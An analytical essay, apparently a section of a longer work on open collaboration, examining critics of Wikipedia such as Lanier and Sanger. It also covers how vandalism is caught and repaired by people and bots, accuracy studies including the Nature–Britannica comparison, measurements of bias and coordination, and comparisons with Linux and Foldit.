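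Clay Shirky, who studied online communities, argued in the same Edge debate that "hive mind" is a catchphrase of people who don't know how Wikipedia works. A small group designs and enforces its policies, and its contributors want the respect of knowledgeable peers, as Linux programmers do. Benkler agreed with much of Lanier's essay, but called voluntary cooperation between individuals the "polar opposite of Maoism". Jimmy Wales denied having any particular faith in collectives. In *Response to Jaron Lanier’s Digital Maoism*, Rushkoff (2006) accepted that a poorly developed group mind might decide that any one of us is a threat, but found it hard to be afraid of Wikipedia's contributors.

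The replies largely refute the picture of an anonymous mob. They are a much weaker answer to the complaint about the loss of voice, because someone who reads only the article won't see the signed arguments behind it. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who defended Wikipedia, conceded that the entries taken alone can be "a little papery". Wikipedia also may not fail Lanier's test as badly as he thought. If Shirky is right, individuals do control its quality, so it meets the third condition. It clearly fails the second, since no single number measures how good an article on the French Revolution is. Lanier's rule therefore implies that Wikipedia is unreliable, which someone could check by examining the articles.

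### Larry Sanger, from co-founder to critic

Larry Sanger's objections to Wikipedia carry special weight because he helped to build it. In *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*, Sanger recounts that Wales's company hired him to start a free encyclopedia, Nupedia, which made slow progress. He says he began to imagine a wiki version when a friend told him about wikis on 2 January 2001. In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, he says that he led Wikipedia for its first 14 months and was responsible for several of its basic policies, including neutrality and the rule against original research. He left in 2002.

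Sanger's first public complaint, in late 2004, was that Wikipedia did not respect expertise. Many people answered that its success had shown experts to be unnecessary. In the *Edge* debate he called this attitude "epistemic collectivism", the view that what a large group believes deserves more weight than what experts know. He agreed with Lanier that it was spreading, but still called Wikipedia "a great project". He valued it as an efficient way to organise intellectual labour, but thought nobody had yet worked out how to get the truth from it.

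Later in 2006 Sanger launched Citizendium, a rival encyclopedia in which experts would guide the public. Shirky predicted that it would fail. In the Institute for the Future of the Book's summary, he argued that experts' authority depends on institutions and customs, and that Citizendium had no institution strong enough to make volunteers defer to them. According to Beutler Ink's *Breakin' up*, Sanger called Wikipedia "broken beyond repair" in 2007, and Citizendium has a little over 16,000 articles today. That is a tiny fraction of English Wikipedia's total. Shirky's prediction has held up well, but the comparison is not a clean test of expert guidance, because Citizendium started five years after a free competitor that was already widely known. Its small size also doesn't show whether its individual articles are worse.

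Sanger's main worry shifted over time from ignorance to the control of a shared project by an organised faction. He came to think that Wikipedia had a left-wing bias which its rules and administrators protected. Rindsberg's *Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger reveals heavy influence of anonymous accounts* quotes him as saying that, despite criticising Wikipedia for years, he had never before offered a thorough plan for reform. He published one on 29 September 2025. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that he also announced his return as an editor that day.

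Sanger wants to end decision-making by consensus because he thinks it hides legitimate dissent behind apparent unanimity. He would also abolish the list in which editors rate the reliability of commonly used sources, let the public rate articles, and stop the most powerful administrators from remaining anonymous. He wants an elected legislature to decide on editorial reforms because he thinks there is no established way to make them and few significant changes have happened since 2006.

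The case for these proposals is stronger than the usual complaint that Wikipedia contains mistakes. Editors can restore a page after a vandal damages it, but a faction that controls the rules can decide which version they restore, and everything will still look in order. More reverting doesn't help if the people doing it are the problem. Wikipedia could therefore succeed against vandals and still fail in a way that its own defences can't correct.

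Sanger's critics objected to his remedies for different reasons. The education writer Stephen Downes was also concerned about how Wikipedia's editors manage themselves, but rejected top-down management as the solution. The Wikipedia Flood (2025), a blog that considers Wikipedia's coverage antisemitic, shared Sanger's complaint about reform but objected that the same editors would fill his legislature. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* defended anonymity, noting that House Republicans had demanded information about editors over their coverage of Israel and Palestine. Neither objection shows that capture hasn't happened, but the legislature might well reproduce it, and naming administrators makes them easier to intimidate as well as easier to hold to account.

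In June 2026, the dispute led editors to ban Sanger from Wikipedia indefinitely for canvassing, or trying to influence its decisions from outside. He had proposed an official group of editors, WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, to bring in a wider range of views. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, he told his 91,000 followers on X that editors were debating the proposal, and linked to the discussion. Editors first banned him before the required 72 hours of discussion had passed, then briefly lifted the ban and reimposed it. Business Standard's *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site* reports that a press officer said the policies apply equally to everyone. *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026) reports that Sanger denied canvassing and compared the procedure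 to a kangaroo court.

The rule against canvassing is meant to stop people with large followings from packing a discussion, which would itself be a form of capture. But it also makes it harder to challenge a faction that is already in place, because its opponents can't recruit supporters to join the discussion. Both sides can therefore sincerely say they are protecting Wikipedia from capture. The ban doesn't settle which side is right. That depends on whether the articles are slanted, and the fairness of one disciplinary hearing is very indirect evidence of slant.

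### Measurement or one striking success?

None of the three people who became more hopeful cited a measurement of how much vandalism Wikipedia suffered or how quickly editors repaired it. Vinge called Wikipedia's success remarkable. Nielsen had several examples and a plausible explanation. He also suggested an experiment in which two groups would take an IQ test, one of them with access to the web, but he had not run it. Kelly rightly called Wikipedia "an existence proof". It was enough to refute his earlier belief that such an encyclopedia was impossible, but it doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

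How far one success should change someone's mind depends a lot on how they came to notice it. Suppose that in 2000 someone gives a 10 percent chance to the hopeful view, on which an open project has an even chance of lasting ten years. They give 90 percent to the gloomy view, on which it has a 2 percent chance. If they pick one project in advance and it lasts, they should raise the hopeful view to about 74 percent. Now suppose that a hundred projects start, and they hear only that at least one has lasted. On the gloomy view there was still an 87 percent chance of hearing this, so the hopeful view should rise only to about 11 percent. (These numbers are made up, and the calculation treats the projects as independent.)

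Kelly's case is closer to the first, since he says he looked at Wikipedia near its beginning and expected little. Vinge's is closer to the second because, as far as the record shows, he first mentioned Wikipedia after it had become famous. His caution about an unfinished story was therefore appropriate.

The critics also relied little on measurement. Lanier drew on his biography, his consulting work and one day's headlines from a news aggregator. He discussed a comparison in *Nature* that found Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* about equally accurate, but objected that it covered scientific topics, on which Wikipedia would naturally do well. Sanger had first-hand knowledge of Wikipedia, but mostly as it was before 2002. In the 2006 debate, Viégas and Wattenberg came closest to checking a claim against the record, by examining the edit history of one article.

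## Why did vandals not destroy Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's contributors were already discussing vandals about six weeks after the site opened in January 2001. Their page, *DisRuption*, apparently dates from the beginning of March and survives in Wikipedia 10K Redux, a reconstruction of the site's earliest edits by the internet researcher Joseph Reagle. They asked why "assorted spammers, idiots, nuts, etc." would not disrupt a site that anyone can edit. They answered that the software saves all the recent edits, so anyone who knows how can quickly restore a ruined page. Irresponsible people know this too, they added, and so "have little incentive to try to wreak havoc". A slightly earlier copy in Wikipedia 10K Redux lacks the instructions for finding old versions, so someone evidently noticed they were missing and added them.

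Kelly gave much the same explanation seven years later. It combines a claim about repair with one about deterrence, and the second has not held up well. The contributors' evidence for deterrence was that neither the original wiki, which the programmer Ward Cunningham had started in 1995, nor Wikipedia had yet had much trouble. But few vandals had heard of either site. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, counted about 2.1 million incidents of damage to the English edition between September 2002 and October 2006. Someone who wants to see a rude word in an encyclopedia can enjoy it even if it is soon removed.

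Wikipedia survived mainly because its editors kept undoing the damage, which they could do only when they noticed it. The ease of repair may also have discouraged some vandals, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

### What happens to a bad edit

Suppose a student replaces the article on otters with an insult. The insult appears at once, but anyone can restore the article from the page's history in a few seconds, and experienced editors can do it with one click. Nobody has to write the article again, so *k*, the damage each Breaker does in the earlier model of Makers and Breakers, is close to zero. The main work left is watching for vandalism.

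Volunteers patrol a page called "recent changes", which lists the latest edits across the site. Editors can also add articles they care about to a personal watchlist to see any changes to them. In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004), Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave asked a small sample of frequent users how they keep watch. These users knew the regular contributors to their pages by name and closely checked edits from anyone unfamiliar.

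Since 2006, programs have removed some of the vandalism. That year, vandals were adding references to Squidward, a cartoon character, all over the encyclopedia. An administrator called Tawker responded by writing a bot that looked for tell-tale text and removed it within moments (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, 2012). A later bot, ClueBot NG, scores each edit with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and reverts those with the worst scores. By 2012 it was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, in a median time of five seconds.

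A bot like this has to be cautious, because most edits are honest. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 edits are damaging, which is roughly the share of versions that Priedhorsky and colleagues found to be damaged, and that a bot catches half of them but wrongly reverts one good edit in a hundred. It will revert 25 bad edits and nine or ten good ones, so more than a quarter of its reverts will be mistakes. A stricter threshold protects more good edits but lets more vandalism through.

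People therefore deal with the less obvious cases, often with software that picks out suspicious edits. Huggle shows volunteers these edits one at a time, and they approve or reject each with a single click. STiki, a similar tool for trusted users, also considers when an edit was made and its author's reputation, as *VEWS* (2015) explains. *VEWS* proposes a method that tries to identify vandals from their behaviour, without analysing the text of their edits. The method worked best when combined with the textual clues that ClueBot NG and STiki use, which suggests that both behaviour and text help to identify vandals.

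If the student keeps coming back, an administrator can block the account or the network address. Administrators can also protect a page so that only certain users may edit it. By 2004, only administrators could edit Wikipedia's front page. These measures can stop an attack that reverting alone would not, but they also shut out honest people, so a project that used them everywhere would no longer be open.

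### How many readers see the damage?

Suppose vandals damage a page once a week and readers visit it at a steady rate. The share of visits on which readers see damage equals the share of the week the page stays damaged. That is about one visit in 2,000 if repair takes five minutes, and one in seven if it takes a day. The vandals are equally active in both cases, but most people would put up with the page in the first case and give up on it in the second.

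The calculation assumes that traffic is even, that vandals strike only once a week, and that somebody eventually repairs the damage completely. It also has to use the mean repair time, because on these assumptions one incident that lasts a month does as much harm as several thousand that last five minutes.

Viégas and colleagues invented a way of drawing an article's history in which each version is a vertical line and each author has a colour, so a mass deletion appears as a gap. The article on abortion had several gaps, but these disappeared when the versions were spaced by date, because the deletions had been repaired so quickly. The researchers saw the same pattern in almost every vandalised page they examined by hand.

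The researchers then searched the whole database, as of May 2003, for versions at least 90 percent shorter than the page had been at its longest. Excluding redirects and edits by administrators, they found 3,574. These versions lasted a median of 2.8 minutes but a mean of 7.7 days. Many of the deletions seemed well intentioned, so the researchers also picked out 47 in which the remaining text contained a particular obscenity, all of which looked unmistakably malicious. These lasted a median of 1.7 minutes and a mean of 1.8 days.

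People usually quote median repair times. In the worked example, the median of 1.7 minutes gives a damaged share of about 0.02 percent, but the mean of 1.8 days gives 26 percent. A single neglected page could produce this difference. If 46 of the 47 obscene deletions had lasted two minutes and the other twelve weeks, the mean would be about 1.8 days. The harm depends on how many people looked at a page while it was damaged. Hardly anyone can have been reading a page that stayed obscene for twelve weeks, so the mean probably exaggerates the harm about as badly as the median understates it.

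Priedhorsky and colleagues tried to measure this. Nobody had kept a full record of past visits to each article, so they estimated them from a sample of Wikipedia's server logs from spring 2007, adjusting for growth in total traffic and in the number of articles. By their method, an article with 1,000 views a day in 2007 had about 300 a day in June 2004. This assumes that each article's popularity relative to the others stays roughly the same, which is doubtful for a film star but reasonable for most subjects.

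The study labelled a version as damaged if an editor had later reverted it with a comment about vandalism or with an anti-vandalism tool. Three judges checked 676 reverted versions without seeing the comments. By their judgment, 77 percent of the versions labelled as damaged were damaged, and the method found 62 percent of all the damaged versions in the sample.

Of an estimated 51 billion page views, 188 million (0.37 percent) were of damaged pages. The method misses more damage than it wrongly counts, so a corrected figure would be closer to 0.46 percent, if its errors are unrelated to a page's popularity. Either way, fewer than one view in 200 included damage that an editor later reverted, which is good evidence that most readers were seeing what Wikipedia's editors wanted them to see.

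Incidents varied widely in how often they were viewed before repair. Editors repaired 42 percent within one estimated view, so these did practically no harm to readers. But 11 percent lasted for more than 100 views, and the average over all incidents was about 90. A fairly small number of long-lasting incidents must therefore account for most of the damage that people saw.

Some of these happened on pages one would expect to be safe. In January 2006 someone deleted all the text of the article "Message". It stayed blank for 35 hours and received about 120,000 views, partly because it was the top Google result for the word. People edited the article only about once every 19 days, and the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. Tens of thousands of people saw the blank page, and possibly none of them was an editor. This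 casts some doubt on Vinge's hope that a broad public would protect what the Makers build.

In October 2006, editors usually repaired the article "Wiki" within minutes or hours, but vandals damaged it so often that over 10 percent of its 3.1 million views were of a damaged version.

Repairs can also be incomplete. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on Daniel Baldwin, an American actor, with a claim that he was a college student and frequent liar. The next day somebody removed the false text but forgot to restore the real introduction. The article went through five more versions before somebody restored it in February 2006. Viégas's survival times would have counted this as a success, because they measure how soon another version replaced the damaged one.

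### The damage that nobody counted

The figures on repair are least reliable for subtle errors. Priedhorsky and colleagues had judges sort 308 incidents of damage by type, allowing more than one type per incident. Nonsense appeared in 53 percent and offensive text in 28 percent. Only 9 percent were mass deletions, the kind of damage that Viégas and her colleagues had timed. Misinformation appeared in 20 percent, but the judges often disagreed about it. At least one judge saw it in 126 incidents, while all three saw it in only 28.

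The judges had an advantage over ordinary readers because they knew that somebody had reverted every edit in their sample. A reader looking up the date of a treaty usually doesn't already know it, so can't tell that a vandal has changed it. One editor of an article on the Japanese idea of *uchi-soto* changed the translation of *uchi* from "inside" to "house". The word can mean either, but only "inside" fits the article, and a reader would have to know Japanese quite well to see this.

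The study misses errors that nobody noticed, because nobody reverted them. A careful hoax can also survive unnoticed. The low share of damaged views is therefore strong evidence that Wikipedia can remove swearing, blank pages and nonsense, but much weaker evidence that its articles are accurate.

### Did the bots save Wikipedia?

The argument that sabotage wins holds only if open projects suffer more as they grow, and for several years Wikipedia did. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that a page view was about 14 times as likely to show a damaged article in 2006 as in 2003. (The raw figures showed an 18-fold rise, but part of this came from a change in how editors wrote their comments.) Individual incidents lasted about as long as before, so the rise came from more frequent damage. In October 2006, the last month they studied, 0.67 percent of views showed damage, a small share that would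 have become large after a few more years of growth at the same rate.

The rise seems to have stopped in mid-2006, just as anti-vandalism bots came into wide use. The researchers suggested that the bots had stopped it, though they had only a few months of later data and admitted it was too early to be sure. They expected vandals to keep trying to defeat the bots.

A more direct test came when ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these breakdowns as natural experiments and found that edits took almost twice as long to revert without the bot. People and other programs took over its work. They undid a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

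In the worked example, doubling the repair time from five minutes to ten would raise the share of damaged visits from 0.05 percent to 0.1 percent, which is worse for readers but far too little to destroy an encyclopedia. The breakdowns therefore suggest that Wikipedia could survive without any one bot for at least a few weeks. They don't show how it would have managed without any automation, because volunteers still had Huggle and other tools, or whether people would have kept up the extra work for years.

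Without bots, volunteers might not have checked every edit. Priedhorsky and colleagues proposed having people review each edit within seconds, and calculated how much labour this would need. At 280,000 edits a day and 30 seconds per edit, checking each edit once would take 28,000 people five minutes a day. The English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors, meaning account holders who made at least five edits a month, at its peak in March 2007. Half of them would have had to spend time every day reading edits, most of which were fine, and would have had less time to write.

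### What the defence cost

The same tools that removed vandalism also rejected people who were trying to help. Halfaker and colleagues investigated why the number of active editors had started to fall in 2007, and whether newcomers had become worse. They sampled 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia editors judged each newcomer's first editing session without knowing when it took place. Newcomers counted as desirable if they made valuable contributions or at least tried to.

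The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92 percent in early 2005 to 80 percent in early 2006, and then stayed fairly steady. What changed afterwards was how the site treated them. In the first half of 2006, 6.1 percent of desirable newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session, and a year later 18.2 percent did. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months after they started fell from 25.6 percent to 11.7 percent. (Each half-year has only about 80 desirable newcomers, so any one of these percentages could easily be several points out.)

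The researchers then used a statistical model to predict who would stay, allowing for factors such as how many edits a newcomer had made. Among desirable newcomers, a revert in the first session was associated with about 40 percent lower odds of staying. If the revert came from a bot or a tool like Huggle, the odds were almost 90 percent lower still, but this estimate is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no extra effect to a nearly total one. In a much larger sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the odds of staying after a revert by a tool were roughly half those after an ordinary revert. That sample includes vandals, whom Wikipedia presumably did not want to keep.

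Rejection plausibly drove some good people away, but reverts in the first session can't explain most of the fall in the share of desirable newcomers who stayed. Even if every desirable newcomer who was reverted in that session had given up at once, the increase in reverts between 2006 and 2007 would have lowered the share from 25.6 percent to about 22 percent. It actually fell to 11.7 percent. Later reverts, deleted articles and unfriendly warnings may account for some of the rest. In the model, a decline over the years also remains after allowing for rejection, so some of the cause may lie outside Wikipedia's quality control.

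The study's evidence about how editors treated newcomers is easier to interpret. Wikipedia's custom is that editors should discuss a reverted edit on the article's discussion page. When new editors did so in 2010, the people who had reverted them by hand replied 56 percent of the time, but users of Huggle replied only 7 percent of the time. Some newcomers tried to reason with the bots (918 people made 2,250 attempts), but none of the major bots could answer. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated or semi-automated tool, and that message was often a warning.

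Huggle's users may have been no ruder than other editors, but the program lets them judge edits quickly and offers only the choice between accepting and rejecting. An editor who comes across a clumsy but useful paragraph while reading might rewrite it, while someone working through a queue of several hundred suspicious edits is more likely to reject it.

Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules. Wikipedia's editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies or guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011, people made only 16 proposals. New editors were also more likely than experienced ones to have their changes to existing rules reverted. This fits Sanger's complaint that there have been few significant reforms since 2006, but it doesn't show that a faction was responsible, since a project that already has many rules may need fewer new ones.

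Blocking has also shut out useful people. Tor hides its users' network addresses, which lets vandals get round blocks, so Wikipedia has tried to keep Tor users from editing. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) examined Tor edits that slipped through. After 2013, when the blocking had become much more effective, these edits were about as good as those of other people without accounts, judged by how well their words survived later editing. They were better than first-time editors' work, but not as good as that of registered editors in general. This result does not support the idea that most people who hide their address want to do harm, though only a few edits got through in those years, and the people who made them may not have been typical of those the block kept out.

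The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia fell from a peak of 56,400 in 2007 to roughly 30,000 by 2014, then levelled off. In the early 2020s it was somewhat above that low but still well below the peak. Meanwhile, the number of articles grew from about 1.75 million in the spring of 2007 to over 7 million in 2025. In 2007 there were about 31 articles for each active editor. There would now be about 124 even if all 56,400 editors had stayed, so each editor has at least four times as many articles to look after. Bots can do much of the extra patrolling, but they are least useful against plausible false statements on pages that nobody is watching.

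## How good is the work that open collaboration produces?

Wikipedia articles may contain mistakes even after editors have removed the vandalism. In December 2005, the science journal *Nature* made the best-known attempt to measure how often this happens, by comparing Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its reporters picked 50 scientific subjects, took the entry on each from both websites, and sent each pair to an expert without identifying the sources. They received 42 usable reviews and counted the factual errors, omissions and misleading statements the reviewers had found.

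The reporters counted 162 mistakes in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per entry against three. Each encyclopedia had only four serious mistakes, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept. The worst entry was on Dmitri Mendeleev, who helped to create the periodic table. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about him, found 19 mistakes in Wikipedia's version and 8 in *Britannica*'s. Some were trivial. Gordin said Mendeleev was the 13th child in his family, while Wikipedia listed him as the 14th and *Britannica* as the 17th. Several reviewers also found the Wikipedia entry they read confusing and badly organised, but the reporters did not count comments on style.

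### Britannica's objections and Nature's reply

In March 2006 Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction from *Nature*. Its response, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), objected first to the texts that the reviewers had read. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and so could have reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. Another received an "article" on the aldol reaction, a way of joining carbon compounds, that *Nature*'s staff had assembled from two entries and a linking passage they wrote themselves. Other texts came from yearbooks or from an encyclopedia for students. The company also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer had marked the Italian town name "Crotone" as a misspelling of "Crotona", although "Crotone" is the standard form. The company also objected to *Nature*'s announcement that Wikipedia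 "comes close" to *Britannica*, because Wikipedia had a third more errors.

Nature (2006) refused to retract. Its editors said that they had used whatever *Britannica*'s site offered on a subject because they were comparing the two websites, and that they had taken excerpts from both encyclopedias. In a longer reply, *Nature* accepted that its spliced version of the aldol article might have confused the reviewer, though two of the four mistakes the reviewer found were factual errors unrelated to the splicing. The editors admitted that they had not checked the reviewers' claims. But the reviewers didn't know which entry was which, so their mistakes should have counted against both encyclopedias equally. *Britannica* had disputed fewer than half of the 123 points against it.

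The argument from blind review is good, but blind review protects the comparison less than *Nature* claimed. Suppose the reviewers wrongly reported 40 errors in each encyclopedia. The true counts would then be 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would have 47 percent more errors instead of 32 percent more. Adding the same number of false errors to both counts doesn't change the difference between them, but it makes the percentage gap smaller. Blind review also can't correct for showing reviewers an unrepresentative part of a long article.

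Britannica's own check was one-sided, however, because nobody tried as hard to dispute the 162 errors found in Wikipedia. The fairest reading is that in 2005 Wikipedia was somewhat less accurate than *Britannica* on science, probably by a third or more, and that serious errors were uncommon in both. That is an impressive result for volunteers after less than five years of work. As Lanier objected, it tells us little about other subjects. It also describes a version of Wikipedia that people have since rewritten many times.

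### What is known about accuracy and coverage since then

Nobody appears to have repeated *Nature*'s blind test on a large scale with recent articles, so the newer evidence is piecemeal. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, checked articles on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks. The information was 99.7 percent accurate but only about 84 percent complete. Drugs are an easy case, since the facts are well established and medically trained people are interested in the articles.

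A less flattering result comes from a Wikipedia editor who recently used ChatGPT to look for mistakes in 31 "featured" articles, the ones that editors rate highest. The editor judged that it had found at least one real mistake in 28 of them. A long article may make several hundred factual claims, so one with a single mistake can still be more than 99 percent accurate. Only one person decided what counted as a mistake, and no other encyclopedia was checked for comparison. Still, all 31 articles had passed Wikipedia's most demanding review, which had evidently missed some errors.

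Grokipedia, Wikipedia's newest large competitor, went online in October 2025. It is written by the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk predicted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". A few weeks later it had 885,000 articles to English Wikipedia's 7.1 million, according to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2025). *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles its researchers collected were derived from Wikipedia and were on average 90 percent similar to the originals. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) compared 1,800 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were usually longer, with fewer references per word. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that Grokipedia is less reliable than Wikipedia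 where the two differ.

None of this measures how accurate Wikipedia is, and an error that Grokipedia copied will be in both. It does suggest that in 2025 even a rich company that disliked Wikipedia found it easier to start from the volunteers' text than to do without it. (The text is also free, which must have helped.)

Volunteers have the clearest advantage in coverage, since *Britannica*'s online edition had only about 120,000 articles in 2012. But people write about what interests them, and Wikipedia's rules require published sources independent of the subject, so it tends to neglect subjects that other people have neglected. Only about a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are of women. Donna Strickland had no article when she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018. An editor had rejected a draft submitted earlier that year because its sources did not show that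 she was notable enough.

### When do extra contributors help?

Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut, who study online groups, found in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (2008) that adding editors to an article improved it only if they coordinated in a suitable way, and otherwise harmed it. They compared changes in articles' quality ratings with the number of editors and the way they worked. They distinguished between explicit coordination, in which editors plan an article on its discussion page, and implicit coordination, in which a few people do most of the writing and so give it a structure that others can add to. When an article had many editors, implicit coordination helped but explicit coordination did not. Both methods made more difference while an article was still taking shape.

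Discussion stops working as a group grows because the number of possible disagreements rises much faster than the number of editors. Ten editors make 45 pairs who might disagree about how to organise an article on the French Revolution, and a hundred make 4,950. But a hundred people can correct a hundred dates without consulting one another. In *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, Kittur, Lee and Kraut found that extra editors helped with tasks that need little coordination but tended to hurt those that need a lot. This fits what *Nature*'s reviewers noticed, since a crowd can get the facts in an entry nearly right, one at a time, and still leave it badly organised.

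It may also matter who the editors are. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied whether editors with opposing politics write better or worse articles together. Most editors don't state their politics, so the researchers scored each one from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on how much text they had added to articles on American liberalism and on American conservatism. Editors who had written little on either scored close to zero. The researchers measured how mixed an article's editors were by the variance of these scores, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and 1 if half the group is at each extreme. They graded the articles with a program trained on Wikipedia editors' ratings.

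Among about 12,600 articles on politics, a rise of 1 in the variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.1 for 161,000 articles on social issues and 1.8 for 50,000 on science. However, a rise of 1 means going from perfect agreement to two equal camps of extremists, and the variance among all the editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the model holds for small changes, a rise of 0.04 multiplies the odds by about 1.12. This benefit is modest, but it would still surprise anyone who expects political opponents to ruin each other's work.

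The measurements were also rough. The scores for political leaning correlated at only 0.35 with how editors described themselves in a survey, a figure based on 28 people. The grading program chose the exact grade 63 percent of the time and was rarely off by more than one grade. The researchers allowed for an article's length and its numbers of edits and editors, but they acknowledged that people who choose to work with political opponents may differ from people who avoid them. If editors were assigned to groups at random, politically mixed groups might do no better than the others.

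The way mixed groups behave makes the effect more believable. On discussion pages, the most mixed third of groups covered a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least mixed third, but used a vocabulary 23 percent more diverse. They argued more but were less abusive, and they cited Wikipedia's rules more often. One editor recalled a fierce dispute over a page related to homosexuality and admitted that it had left the article "in a better state". But editors who tried alone to correct an article maintained by a group of like-minded editors got into more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans.

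James Evans, one of the researchers, credited the shared rules. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, he predicted that a community without them would have shorter conversations and produce lower-quality work. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Wikipedias in Serbo-Croatian languages, likewise treats political division among Serbian editors as a strength.

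Shi and colleagues found that among articles of the same length with the same number of edits, those with more editors tended to have lower grades, which supports Kittur and Kraut. It seems better for a few people to keep returning to an article than for many people to change it once each.

### Does revision make articles fairer?

An article can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, found 3,918 subjects in American politics on which both Wikipedia and *Britannica* had an article in June 2012. They searched the articles for a thousand phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress especially favour, such as "death tax", a Republican term for the estate tax. They measured an article's slant as the balance between the two parties' phrases, and its bias as the size of that slant, whichever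 party it favoured.

Wikipedia and *Britannica* both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia more so, and Wikipedia's articles were also more biased. Most of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words, compared with 1,778 for *Britannica*'s, so they had more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was very slightly less biased. Which comparison is fairer depends on how much of an article people read, because someone who stops after the first few paragraphs won't see most of the loaded phrases in a long one.

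Heavily revised articles were closer to neutral. Bias fell by 0.01 with each doubling of the number of revisions and rose by 0.02 with each doubling of length, so an article that doubled in length would need about four times as many revisions to stay as balanced. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions, which Greenstein and Zhu thought was not enough to remove its bias.

The figures all come from a single date, so they can't show that any particular article improved as people worked on it. In an earlier study, from 2012, the same researchers concluded that revision had not changed articles' slant very much, according to Wikipedia's article *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*. Wikipedia had become more balanced on average because newer articles expressed opposite views to older ones. Readers of a slanted article on taxation get little benefit from an article on gun control that slants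 the other way. Revision plausibly makes articles fairer, but this evidence is far from conclusive.

The method also counts words regardless of how they are used, so an article that quotes "death tax" to criticise it scores as Republican. With these reservations, the study gives Sanger's complaint about left-wing bias some support for 2012. It gives less support to his explanation, because *Britannica* leaned the same way without any faction of anonymous administrators, and the two encyclopedias differed only slightly.

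### From compiling knowledge to creating it

Wikipedia's rule against original research limits contributors to summarising what other people have already published, so a good encyclopedia is weak evidence that a crowd can discover or invent things. Benkler, who defended Wikipedia against Lanier, had proposed in *Coase's Penguin* (2002) that open collaboration is much better suited to work that meets three conditions. The work must divide into modules that people can do independently, many of the modules must be small enough to do in a spare ten minutes, and combining them, which includes rejecting the bad ones, must take little effort. An encyclopedia meets these conditions unusually well, since a contributor can add one fact and another can revert it.

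Software is a harder test, because one faulty line can stop an entire program. In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced on Usenet that he was writing a free operating system as a hobby. He wrote the first version of Linux himself, then strangers began to send him corrections and additions, and other people have since written most of the code. Each part, such as the code for a network card, has its own maintainer, who passes accepted changes up to Torvalds or one of his deputies. Git, which Torvalds wrote in 2005, records and merges the changes. All of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux since 2017, which is strong evidence of its quality.

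By 2017, developers known to be unpaid were making only about 8 percent of the changes to Linux, according to the Linux Foundation, so its reputation as a triumph of volunteers is fair only for its early years. Companies pay people to write code that the companies need and to review other people's code. Linux therefore meets Benkler's third condition only in part, because putting it together takes a great deal of skilled labour, but the companies find that labour worth paying for. Torvalds had also modelled his system on Unix, which dates from about 1970, so contributors knew from the start what sort of thing they were building and could divide up the work accordingly.

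Foldit, a game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008, comes closer to discovery. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Players reshape the chain on screen, and the software scores each shape by its estimated energy. Real proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes, so a good score suggests a realistic shape, and players can recognise progress without knowing any biochemistry.

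In 2011 the players helped solve the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys, a problem specialists had worked on for more than ten years. Within three weeks the players had a model good enough for crystallographers to work out the rest from X-ray data. The model came from a team in which one player improved a shape that others had already refined. Players later designed proteins that don't exist in nature. Scientists made 146 of these designs in the laboratory and reported in 2019 that 56 of them folded into stable proteins.

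This is real creation, and a clear case of amateurs succeeding where experts had failed. But scientists chose the puzzles, software scored the attempts, and laboratory tests showed which designs worked. The players contributed persistence and an eye for shapes. They have also lost their advantage in the original task, predicting the shapes of natural proteins, because AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind, has made most of that work unnecessary since 2020.

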